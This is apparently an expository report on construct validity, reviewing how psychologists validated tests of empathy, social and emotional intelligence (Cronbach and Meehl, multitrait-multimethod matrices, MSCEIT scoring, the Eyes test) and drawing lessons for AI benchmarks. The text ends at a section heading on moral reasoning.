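# Construct Validity in Benchmarks of AI Empathy and Moral Reasoning: Lessons from Human Testing

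## Construct validity and how a distinct capacity is shown

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where most qualities of interest, such as intelligence, anxiety, empathy or moral reasoning, cannot be observed directly. Researchers infer them from questionnaire answers or choices in laboratory tasks. Psychologists call a trait or capacity inferred in this way a construct.

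Over the past century, psychologists have built many tests of social intelligence, emotional intelligence, empathy and moral reasoning, hoping to capture something that ordinary intelligence tests miss. Scores on these tests often overlapped heavily with general ability, verbal skill, personality or political outlook. Researchers now report scores for the same capacities in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The methods psychologists developed to examine their own tests can help determine whether an empathy benchmark measures empathy.

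### Why a plausible test is not enough

Many early studies of empathy had a judge watch a stranger for a short time and then predict the stranger's answers to a questionnaire, treating more accurate predictions as a sign of greater empathy. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, cite a mathematical analysis showing that this inference is unsound, because the scores depend partly on how the judge perceives people in general. For instance, a judge who assumes that everyone gives typical answers will do well with most strangers without having perceived anything about them individually.

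Psychologists already had two ways of checking a test, but neither helps much with empathy. One is to correlate scores with the outcome the tester cares about. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle need not care about blocks, provided the scores predict good work. The other is to define a field, such as the spelling of English words, and sample from it fairly. But psychologists have no agreed outcome that is equivalent to empathy, and no list of all empathic acts to sample from. Expert opinion is not a better standard. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid and, when pressed, admits that the patient was rather easygoing but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Such a rating is another fallible measure, so there is no special reason to judge the test against it.

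### A network of predictions

Their own proposal was to treat the claim "this test measures anxiety" as a small scientific theory. A construct gets its meaning from what they call a nomological network, which is a set of laws, some only statistical, that link the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The network also yields predictions that can fail.

Most of the predictions concern correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two scores rise and fall together across a group; its square gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with the other. In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition. It also correlates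 at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It shows almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although it should correlate with both if it measured ambition. The researcher therefore keeps the anxiety explanation and rejects ambition, relying as much on the near-zero correlations as on the high ones.

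A test can also become more trustworthy than the standard people first used to judge it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. But the readings were more regular than touch, and physicists later explained why mercury expands, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by feel. The first intelligence tests had a similar history. Psychologists kept them because the scores agreed with teachers' opinions of children, and later trusted the scores over the teachers. A disagreement between a benchmark and human raters therefore does not by itself show that the benchmark is invalid, but trusting the benchmark over the raters is justified only if its scores fit more of the nomological network than their ratings do.

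When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow that the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. This makes a test easy to defend after a failure, so they require anyone who rescores the test or amends the theory to gather fresh data before publishing the new version. They also insist that the network be explicit. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may persuade only one of them. Morality and empathy have at least as many rival definitions as aggressiveness does.

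Construct validity is a matter of degree. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle requiring invention, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share. That share is then somewhere between 36 and 84 percent, and honest validation often ends with a range this wide.

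### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this program into a short procedure. It requires evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different tests of the same construct agree, and of discriminant validity, meaning that a test does not merely repeat what tests of other constructs measure.

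They demand both because every score mixes a trait with a method. Someone who likes to tick "strongly agree" will score high on questionnaires about both kindness and courage. Differences in scores that come from the format rather than the construct are called method variance. Method variance alone can make two questionnaires correlate, and a researcher who uses only one method can't tell whether it has. So the researcher measures several traits by several methods and correlates every measure with every other.

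The table below shows invented data for a group of people who described their own empathy, sociability and vocabulary, and whose friends then rated them on the same traits. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated. The bold numbers compare people's self-descriptions with their friends' ratings of the same trait.

| | Empathy (self) | Sociability (self) | Vocabulary (self) | Empathy (friends) | Sociability (friends) | Vocabulary (friends) |
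|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (self) | (0.75) | | | | | |
| Sociability (self) | 0.60 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Vocabulary (self) | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.75) | | | |
| Empathy (friends) | **0.50** | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.75) | | |
| Sociability (friends) | 0.35 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.60 | (0.75) | |
| Vocabulary (friends) | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske make four checks:

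- The bold values should be clearly above zero. At 0.50 they are, and this is the convergent evidence.
- Each bold value should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. For empathy, 0.50 beats 0.35 and 0.10.
- Each bold value should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Vocabulary passes, with 0.50 against 0.35 and 0.30. Empathy fails: people's accounts of their own empathy agree better with their accounts of their own sociability (0.60) than with what their friends say about their empathy.
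- The traits should relate to one another in the same order whichever method is in use. Here empathy and sociability are always the closest pair, and sociability and vocabulary always the most distant.

The correlations also show the effect of the format. Empathy and sociability correlate at 0.60 when measured by the same method and at 0.35 when measured by different methods, a difference of 0.25. The difference is the same for the other two pairs.

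Real data were seldom this clear. Campbell and Fiske reexamined R. L. Thorndike's 1936 comparison of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test with a test of "mental alertness", or ordinary intelligence. Three social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while the three mental alertness subtests correlated at 0.38 to 0.58. The social intelligence subtest on recognizing other people's mental states correlated at 0.47 with a vocabulary test. Campbell and Fiske found no support in these data for social intelligence as a separate dimension. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty.

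An assessment of 124 first-year clinical psychology students found evidence that some traits were distinct. For 13 of the 22 traits, ratings of the same trait correlated clearly above the comparison values in every pairing of raters. Assertiveness ratings correlated at 0.71 between staff and teammates, 0.48 between staff and the students themselves, and 0.46 between teammates and the students. But even for assertiveness, the students' self-ratings correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (0.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (0.46).

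Two limits of the method affect all work that relies on it. First, whether something counts as trait or method depends on the research question. One researcher may treat a tendency to agree with every statement as a source of error, while another may study it as a trait. Second, two quite different methods are enough to show convergence, but no number of comparisons can show that a trait is distinct from *all* others. A researcher can show only that a measure of empathy has little overlap with the particular measures of sociability and vocabulary it was compared with, and a trait left out of the comparison could still account for the scores.

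### How to read a correlation

Unreliable tests hide overlap. If two tests each contain a good deal of chance, their scores will correlate less than the underlying qualities do. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If a new test and an old one have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 and an observed correlation of 0.60, correcting for unreliability means dividing 0.60 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. The product is 0.56 and its square root is about 0.75, so the corrected correlation is about 0.80. The shared variance rises from 36 percent to 64 percent, and the new test, which seemed largely independent of the old one, now looks closely related to it.

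The correction removes chance but leaves method variance in place. In the invented table, half of the variance in every score comes from the trait, a quarter from the method and a quarter from chance, and empathy and sociability themselves correlate at 0.70. Correcting the 0.60 between the two self-descriptions gives 0.80, which is too high because the shared format counts as agreement. The 0.35 between different traits measured by different methods rises only to 0.47, which is too low because variance from the two formats dilutes both scores.

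Campbell and Fiske compared raw correlations by eye and offered no formal tests, and researchers have been working to fix these problems since. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) first estimate the correlations free of measurement error, then test each comparison statistically. They note that more elaborate statistical models of the correlation table often fail to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data designed to fit them, which is one reason researchers still use the original checks.

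Even a very high corrected correlation does not prove that two tests measure the same thing. At 0.80, more than a third of the reliable variance is still unshared. The correlation also depends on who took the tests. In a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but among ten-year-olds alone the correlation nearly disappears. A sample of language models of different sizes and generations is more like the whole school than like one class, so two tests may correlate across it largely because more capable models do better on both.

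A low correlation with general ability counts in favor of a new test only if the test also agrees with other measures of its own construct. A test that assigned scores at random would correlate with nothing and so would appear to measure something distinct. Correlations also shrink when the test-takers are all much alike.

Often the more practical question is whether a new test is worth giving. Incremental validity is what a test adds to the prediction of an outcome once established measures are taken into account. Suppose an ability test correlates at 0.50 with supervisors' ratings of how well nurses handle distressed patients. A new empathy test correlates at 0.30 with the same ratings and at 0.60 with the ability test. Because 0.50 times 0.60 is 0.30, the overlap with ability accounts for all of the empathy test's correlation with the ratings, and adding the test does not improve the prediction.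 If the empathy test had instead correlated at 0.50 with the ratings, the two tests together would explain about 31 percent of the variation in them, against 25 percent for ability alone. The correlation between the tests is 0.60 in both cases, so it is not enough to show whether the new test improves the prediction.

General ability appears in these examples because it is the rival explanation that most often proves correct. Tests of mental ability nearly all correlate positively with one another, and psychologists call the statistical factor that captures this shared variation the general factor, or *g*. A general factor is easy to find but hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61 percent of the systematic variance, the verbal or pictorial form for about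 21 percent, and the difference between mechanical and electrical content for only about 11 percent. The general factor could reflect workshop experience, which the test's makers would want to measure, but it could equally reflect skill at multiple-choice questions or conscientiousness on the day of the test. Researchers have also found a general factor across AI models, which this report calls general capability without claiming that it is the same as human *g*.

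### Where validity resides

Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about what this evidence shows. Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, and includes the values behind a use and its social consequences. He therefore thought the question "is this test valid?" too narrow. Michael Kane later turned this view into a procedure in which the tester states the intended interpretation and defends each assumption that leads from the score to that interpretation.

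The approach suits AI well in one respect, because the same score can support some claims better than others. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The score is fair evidence that the system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, a claim that goes further beyond what the test measures. The consequences of using a benchmark also matter, since the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as a way of deciding which models carry systemic risk.

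Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition than the network account's. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand, regardless of what else temperature correlates with. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute produces the answers rather than how the scores correlate with other tests. This standard is demanding, but it addresses a real weakness of the network account, which is that the expected correlations can appear even when something other than the attribute produces the scores.

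In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) compares the three accounts for language models and sides with Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben argues that the causal account requires researchers to say what it would mean for a model to possess a capacity such as morality, and not only to behave as if it did. Work on the internal mechanisms of models has so far mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model adds numbers or represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The account of Messick and Kane avoids that problem but offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" or "morality" means, and Kane himself conceded that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Networks are also more practical to build for models, because giving the same model dozens of benchmarks is easy, while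 giving the same people dozens of tests is slow and expensive. AI researchers could therefore build richer networks than psychologists have.

Freiesleben would have researchers start with a network from human psychology, so that words like "reasoning" keep the meaning users give them. They would write down the network before writing any questions, build a benchmark for each narrow task in it, and check the correlations against the predictions. If the two don't match, they would revise the network or the benchmark, whichever is at fault. Freiesleben thinks that for now they should usually suspect the benchmark.

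The practical argument is strong, but the borrowed network is more troublesome, as Freiesleben's own illustration shows. The illustration predicts that reasoning scores will rise with working memory and will be independent of emotional intelligence. But the theory of human abilities behind it includes a general factor, which implies positive correlations among abilities, and scored tests of emotional intelligence do correlate with general ability in people. A benchmark for emotional intelligence could therefore fail that check while behaving just as its human counterpart does. Borsboom's worry also still applies in a modest form. If every benchmark in the network uses multiple-choice questions, the scores may agree because of the format. Freiesleben accepts that agreement with the network does not prove a cause, but defends it as the least that a real capacity should show.

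### What benchmark makers do

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far the makers of AI benchmarks follow these practices. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They filtered these by keyword and with a language model, then had 29 experts read the rest, which left 445 papers that each present a benchmark.

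Of the papers, 78 percent defined what they set out to measure, though about half of the definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". About 61 percent of the papers described what they were measuring as a composite of several abilities. Just over half offered any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot easily tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

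Bean and colleagues also found many sources of method variance. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which some models have difficulty producing for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. A language model scored at least some of the answers in 17 percent of the benchmarks. Their worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic. They consider it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but see a problem when people treat the score as a measure of general logical reasoning.

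These figures are uncertain. Where two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and anything after 2024. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice either, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

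About 35 percent of the papers compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, which is a first step toward convergent evidence. Bean and colleagues give no figure for discriminant evidence. None of their questions for reviewers covered whether a benchmark's makers had compared it with benchmarks for *different* abilities, the comparison that the George Washington test failed.

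## Tests of emotional intelligence and their overlap with general ability

Campbell and Fiske found no sign of a separate social intelligence in the George Washington test, which grew out of an idea that the psychologist Edward L. Thorndike proposed in 1920. Thorndike divided intelligence into skill with ideas, with objects and with people. He called skill with people social intelligence, which included both understanding others and behaving sensibly toward them. He expected testing it to require "a genuine situation with real persons", but most of the psychologists who followed him used pencil-and-paper tests.

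### Social intelligence on paper

Fred Moss, a psychologist at George Washington University, devised the best-known test. The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported in October that 1,200 of the university's students had just taken it, and that Moss hoped to learn which of them were "good mixers" who would get along in the world. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, describe the five parts of a later version. Test-takers find a solution to a social problem, match names to faces, answer true-or-false questions about human behavior, name the mental state behind a quoted remark, and choose the best ending for a joke. People who read well and have a large vocabulary have an advantage in most of these tasks, regardless of how they behave around others.

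Scores on Moss's test correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence, and Weis and Süß found no evidence that the scores agreed with other measures of social intelligence. Thorndike's son Robert, with his colleague Stein, reviewed the research in 1937 and also found the scores hard to separate from verbal ability. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, count that review among a series of early studies in which tests of social intelligence correlated strongly with academic ability but not with one another. Landy, in *History, Her Story*, describes the research up to the early 1960s as "a largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with Moss's test.

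The psychologist J. P. Guilford thought the tests were at fault. In the 1960s his group built 23 new ones from photographs, cartoons, drawings and recorded sounds. In one, people see three facial expressions and pick a fourth that belongs with them. The group reported no substantial correlations with general ability. Maureen O'Sullivan, who built many of the tests, recalls that even Lee Cronbach, a leading critic of the field, accepted in 1970 that at least one of the abilities they measured was clearly unique. But when Riggio and colleagues gave four of the tests alongside a vocabulary test in 1991, all four loaded on a single factor with vocabulary and were almost uncorrelated with self-reported social skills.

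A few researchers watched people deal with other people, as Thorndike had wanted. Frederiksen and colleagues (1984) had participants play a doctor interviewing a patient. Few of the correlations between their performance and their academic ability were substantial, and some of those were negative. Weis and Süß think the format explains much of the difference from written tests. A written item describes a social situation in clear sentences, one fact at a time, which makes it more like an academic test than a conversation.

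The same point weakens some of the evidence for social intelligence. Kang and colleagues note that several studies that found it to be distinct had measured academic ability with scored problems and social intelligence with questionnaires, so the difference in format alone could have made the two look distinct. Later studies used several methods for each. Measures of different social abilities correlated with one another at 0.30 to 0.63 and with academic abilities at 0.13 to 0.79. But the researchers tested three statistical models that treated all the social and academic measures as a single ability, and none fit the data. Kang and colleagues conclude that the two are distinct, but acknowledge that no theory of social intelligence specifies how they should differ.

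### The four branches of emotional intelligence

Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence as a scientific construct in 1990 and later narrowed it to four abilities. They wanted to measure it like other abilities, with problems that have better and worse answers. Tests of this kind measure ability emotional intelligence. Other researchers measure trait emotional intelligence by asking people to describe their own emotional dispositions. Wilhelm (2005) found little or no agreement between the two kinds of measure.

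The standard ability test is the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT, published in 2002. It has 141 items and takes 30 to 45 minutes. Each of the four abilities, which its makers call branches, has two tasks:

- **Perceiving emotions:** judging what a face or a picture expresses.
- **Facilitating thought:** judging, for instance, which moods would help with a given task.
- **Understanding emotions:** working out how feelings combine, and how one turns into another.
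- **Managing emotions:** judging how well various actions would bring about a desired feeling in oneself or in someone else.

In the faces task, for example, test-takers look at a photograph and rate how strongly the face shows each of several emotions. Deciding which rating is correct is hard because the test's makers have no answer to look up.

Some items may not have a single correct answer. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (2014) gives the example of a worker who suppresses anger at a supervisor's criticism. This is a good way to handle the emotion if the worker wants to stay on good terms with the supervisor, but a poor one if they want to protect their self-esteem.

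### Who decides the correct answer

Mayer and Salovey first answered the problem with consensus scoring, which counts an answer as correct to the extent that other respondents chose it. Suppose an item shows a smiling woman and offers four descriptions of how she feels. The scoring then goes as follows:

1. A large group of people, the norm group, answers the item. For the MSCEIT it had 5,000 members.
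2. The scorer works out what share of the group chose each answer. Say that 60 percent chose "happy", 20 percent "nervous", 15 percent "proud" and 5 percent "sad".
3. Each test-taker receives the share belonging to the answer they chose, so "happy" earns 0.60 and "nervous" earns 0.20.
4. The scorer combines these values over all the items.

Suppose the woman is in fact nervous and is smiling to hide it. A test-taker who notices the tension around her mouth and answers "nervous" scores 0.20, while one who takes the smile at face value scores 0.60. The perceptive test-taker can't make up the loss on other items, because the highest possible total goes to whoever gives the most popular answer to every item. With a consensus key, test-takers therefore can't raise their scores by noticing what most people miss.

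Suppose an ordinary ability test asked for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. If most of the norm group said ten cents, a consensus key would mark that mistake as the best answer. Difficult items like this separate very able people from merely competent ones, but consensus scoring cannot include them. When most people agree on an answer, the item is easy and nearly everyone scores well. If they divide evenly, all answers earn about the same score, so the item doesn't distinguish between test-takers. Consensus scoring can still identify people who miss what most others see, so it works better at the bottom of the scale than at the top.

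It also tends to reward a judge who assumes that everyone is typical, like the one in Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of empathy. Language models could likewise score well by giving the typical answer, since they learn from vast amounts of human writing.

Consensus scoring has a reasonable defense. A word means what its speakers take it to mean, and a majority of them can hardly be wrong about it. Mayer and Salovey argued that emotional expressions also evolved as signals, so what most people read in a face is a good guide to what it expresses. The argument is strongest for posed expressions and the meanings of emotion words. It is weaker for people who are hiding what they feel, and it does little to show which of four ways of calming a friend would work.

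*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025) describes how the test's makers responded to the objection by adding a second key. They asked experts on emotion to mark the answers they thought correct, then scored test-takers by their agreement with the experts. If 81 percent of the experts chose an answer, a test-taker who chose it received 0.81. The panel had 21 members, according to *Emotional intelligence and academic performance in first and final year medical students*, which used the expert key on the grounds that it was better suited to a measure of ability.

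If experts understand emotions better than the public, the expert key could give credit for insight that the consensus key penalizes. In practice, the choice of key rarely matters. *The Role of Intelligence Quotient and Emotional Intelligence in Cognitive Control Processes* reports a correlation of more than 0.90 between total scores on the two keys, and of 0.76 to 0.91 for the separate branches. This agreement may mean that the public is right about emotions, or that the experts share the public's impressions and blind spots. It would also appear if most items were easy and the experts disagreed with the public on only a few hard ones, which are the items needed to identify exceptional ability. An expert key that scores each answer by the share of 21 specialists who chose it also limits the top score, since nobody can do better than choose the specialists' most popular answer.

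Consensus scoring can itself be done in several ways. MacCann, Roberts and colleagues compared five methods on two MSCEIT tasks taken by 102 people in *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*. One method gives full credit for the most popular answer and none for any other, so "nervous" in the example above would earn zero instead of 0.20. Others give partial credit based on how close a rating is to the group's.

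Researchers have also tried to score answers without relying on a vote. In target scoring, they ask the person in the photograph what they felt, but this works for only some questions, and some people give odd accounts of their feelings. Another method is to derive the answers from a theory of emotion, as MacCann and Roberts did for their Situational Test of Emotional Understanding. That test can mark the majority's answer wrong, but its key depends on the theory being right. *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012), by the test's developers, still defended its scoring against a critique by the psychologist Andrew Maul. For the MSCEIT 2, they switched to what they call veridical scoring, which aims to base the key on what is known to be true about emotions rather than on a vote or a single theory.

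### How much of emotional intelligence is distinct

Davies, Stankov and Roberts (1998) made the first large attempt to separate emotional intelligence from older constructs. In the three studies reported in *Emotional Intelligence*, they gave batteries of emotional, cognitive and personality tests to 530 people. They concluded that little remained of emotional intelligence that was both unique and soundly measured, because the questionnaires overlapped too much with personality and the tests with scored answers were unreliable. In one comparison highlighted by Weis and Süß, a videotaped test of social perception correlated at −0.09 with a test of perceiving emotion in faces. Both tests require people to read others from their appearance, so the scores should have agreed at least somewhat. Correcting for unreliability can do little to change a correlation this close to zero.

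The MSCEIT's immediate predecessor, the Multifactor Emotional Intelligence Scale, did better than these earlier tests. Its total scores correlated at 0.36 with verbal intelligence, and in another study scores on its parts had almost no correlation with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a nonverbal test of reasoning with abstract patterns. But some of its parts had reliabilities as low as 0.31 and 0.40. The MSCEIT's total score has a reliability of about 0.93, so random error is no longer a serious objection, and the debate is now about what the scores measure.

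By then psychologists had largely stopped asking whether intelligence is one ability or many. Tests of different mental abilities typically correlate at about 0.30 to 0.50, which is too high for the abilities to be separate and too low for them to be a single ability. The usual compromise is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a hierarchy with three levels: the general factor, *g*, at the top; 10 to 15 broad abilities, such as verbal knowledge, reasoning with unfamiliar problems and visual processing, in the middle; and the narrow skills that particular tasks measure at the bottom. A new ability can be added to the model even if it is related to *g*, as long as tests of it correlate with one another and measure something more than *g*.

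In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) tested whether emotional intelligence meets that standard. They gave 688 students at colleges and community colleges three tests for each of five established broad abilities, along with two MSCEIT tasks each for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. They compared statistical models of how the scores might be related. A model with only one general ability did not fit well enough, but two other models did. One had eight separate but correlated abilities, three of them emotional. The other was a hierarchy in which emotional intelligence was a broad ability under *g*, with a loading of 0.80, meaning the emotional factor and *g* correlated at 0.80 in the model.

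Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, approached the question through published correlations. They combined more than 2,300 of them from 87 studies with about 24,600 participants. They sorted the tests into three groups. People-centered tests covered social and emotional intelligence, and also "personal intelligence", the ability to understand personality. Thing-centered tests covered numbers, shapes and abstract patterns. Mixed tests, which were mostly verbal, had to do with both. The average correlations, corrected for unreliability, were these:

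| | People-centered | Mixed (mostly verbal) | Thing-centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centered | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Mixed (mostly verbal) | | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Thing-centered | | | 0.74 |

People-centered tests correlate most with one another and least with tests about things, as Bryan and Mayer had predicted. This is fair evidence that people-centered tests share something that tests of number and shape lack. It is weaker evidence that they differ from verbal tests, because their correlation with one another (0.43) is not far above their correlation with verbal tests (0.36). Bryan and Mayer point out that people need verbal ability to understand and answer most tests of either kind. Mayer helped create both the MSCEIT and the main test of personal intelligence, so he has a stake in the result, though he and Bryan made their data public.

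We can roughly estimate the correlation between what the people-centered tests have in common and what the mixed tests have in common by using the correction for unreliability, with the average correlation within each group in place of a test's reliability. This gives 0.36 / √(0.43 × 0.62), or about 0.70. The same calculation for people-centered and thing-centered tests gives about 0.51. So about half of the variance common to the people-centered tests is shared with the mixed tests, which are mostly verbal, and about a quarter with tests of numbers, shapes and patterns. These figures are approximate because the averages come from different studies, but they help explain how MacCann and colleagues could find a loading as high as 0.80 when individual emotional tests correlate so modestly with individual ability tests. Each test's own peculiarities lower its correlation with every other test.

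The average also hides a large difference between tests of emotional intelligence and tests of social intelligence. The emotional intelligence tests correlated at 0.50 with one another and at 0.35 with tests of verbal knowledge. The social intelligence tests correlated at only 0.33 with one another, at 0.38 with verbal knowledge and at 0.23 with emotional intelligence. A corrected correlation of 0.38 means about 14 percent of shared variance, so the early critics seem to have exaggerated when they said that social intelligence was just verbal ability. But they were right that the tests correlate so weakly with one another that it is hard to say what, if anything, they measure in common.

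### Why a place under *g* is a partial vindication

Mental rotation and arithmetic also depend on general ability, yet psychologists still treat spatial and numerical skill as real. Emotional intelligence meets the same standard, which social intelligence did not. Its tests correlate reasonably well with one another, and a model with a separate factor for them fits better than one without. Their correlation with *g* even supports the claim that they measure a form of intelligence, because we would expect such a test to be related to at least some other mental abilities.

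If the emotional factor's loading on *g* is 0.80, general ability accounts for 64 percent of the variation in that factor (0.80 squared), leaving 36 percent for anything specific to emotion. General ability is therefore likely to be a large part of the reason one person outscores another. Many people hoped for more from emotional intelligence, and Daniel Goleman claimed in the subtitle of his 1995 bestseller, *Emotional Intelligence*, that it "can matter more than IQ". A researcher who finds that people with high scores have better marriages or grades has to rule out general ability before crediting skill with emotions.

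Some of the remaining 36 percent may also reflect method variance, such as a tendency to answer as most people would, rather than skill with emotions. Every emotional task in the study by MacCann and colleagues came from the MSCEIT, which scores answers by how well they agree with other people's, whereas the other tests had objectively correct answers. Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure the same trait by different methods, and Bryan and Mayer's data allow a similar comparison. Broad tests of emotional intelligence correlated at 0.52 with one another, and tests of recognizing emotions in faces and voices at 0.57. The correlation between the two types of test was only 0.33, no higher than the 0.35 between emotional intelligence tests as a whole and verbal knowledge.

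According to *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* (2022), researchers have repeatedly found a single higher-order factor across ability tests of emotional intelligence, and the tests have the expected large correlations with intelligence and small to moderate ones with personality. The paper also notes that few researchers have checked whether the items within a task all measure the one ability that the task is supposed to measure.

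Employers need to know whether the scores have incremental validity for job performance. Joseph and Newman (2010) combined the published evidence in a meta-analysis. They proposed that workers must perceive an emotion before they can understand it, and understand it before they can manage it, and that only managing it affects performance directly. The data fit this sequence, but scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence added almost nothing, on average, to what cognitive ability and personality already predicted. Higher scores went with better performance in jobs with a lot of emotional labor, where workers must control or display feelings as part of the work, but with worse performance in jobs with little of it. An ability test might therefore be useful to an employer hiring nurses, but the case for giving it to every applicant is weak.

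Bryan and Mayer are more optimistic. They cite studies in which personal intelligence scores predicted grades in college courses about people, even after controlling for verbal, numerical and spatial ability, but not in science and engineering courses. This difference is encouraging, because a test that measured only general ability should have predicted grades in both. But Bryan and Mayer warn that a new test can improve a prediction without measuring anything new.

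This happens because chance affects scores on every ability test. Suppose that ability correlates at 0.50 with job performance, and that an employer measures it with a test whose reliability is 0.70. The test will explain about 17.5 percent of the variation in performance. If the employer adds a second, equally reliable test of the *same* ability, the two together will explain about 20.6 percent. If the second test had been labeled "emotional intelligence", the extra three percentage points would have looked like evidence for a separate capacity.

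### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

Psychologists often use the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which is much simpler than the MSCEIT, to measure how well people read others. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge introduced it in 1997 and revised it in 2001. The revised version has 36 black-and-white photographs cropped to the area around the eyes. Four words surround each photograph, and the test-taker chooses the one that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling.

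The photographs came from magazines, so the test's makers had no record of what the people in them felt. They chose a word for each picture themselves and kept the items on which enough other people agreed, so the test has the same difficulty as consensus scoring. It is also unclear what the test covers, because some of the words name emotions, such as "irritated", while others, such as "comforting" and "playful", are closer to traits or ways of behaving. Bryan and Mayer classified it as a test of emotional intelligence, but thought it could arguably be classified as a test of personal intelligence instead.

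The first evidence for the test was a difference between groups. In the 2001 study, 15 adults with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism scored lower on average than both the general population and a comparison group of similar IQ. General ability is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, although the groups were very small. Many researchers have since used the scores to compare people within the general population, but the group comparison doesn't show why those people's scores differ.

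Scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test may partly reflect vocabulary. The answers include words such as "aghast" and "despondent", and someone who doesn't know them can fail an item despite reading the eyes correctly. The test includes a glossary for this reason. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) combined results from about 3,600 people and found a correlation of 0.24 with intelligence, equally strong for verbal and nonverbal tests. Taken alone, this modest correlation would support the test's validity. But *A Psychometric Analysis of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (Olderbak and colleagues, 2015) found that the items did not form a single consistent scale. Scores on a shorter set of items that did were strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately related to other measures of perceiving emotion. Under Campbell and Fiske's rules, they should have been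 more strongly related to the other emotion measures than to vocabulary.

Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,461 studies that had used the test, more than half of them with at least one clinical sample. They searched each study for six kinds of validity evidence, including reliability, agreement with similar tests, distinctness from different ones, and differences between groups that ought to differ. They found none of the six in 63 percent of the studies, and the evidence reported in the rest often fell short of accepted standards. They conclude that the validity of the scores is largely unsubstantiated and that findings based on them are hard to interpret. Some of the missing evidence would have been easy to collect. For example, a short vocabulary test in the same session would have let researchers check whether differences in word knowledge could explain their results.

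## Tests of moral reasoning, verbal ability and political outlook

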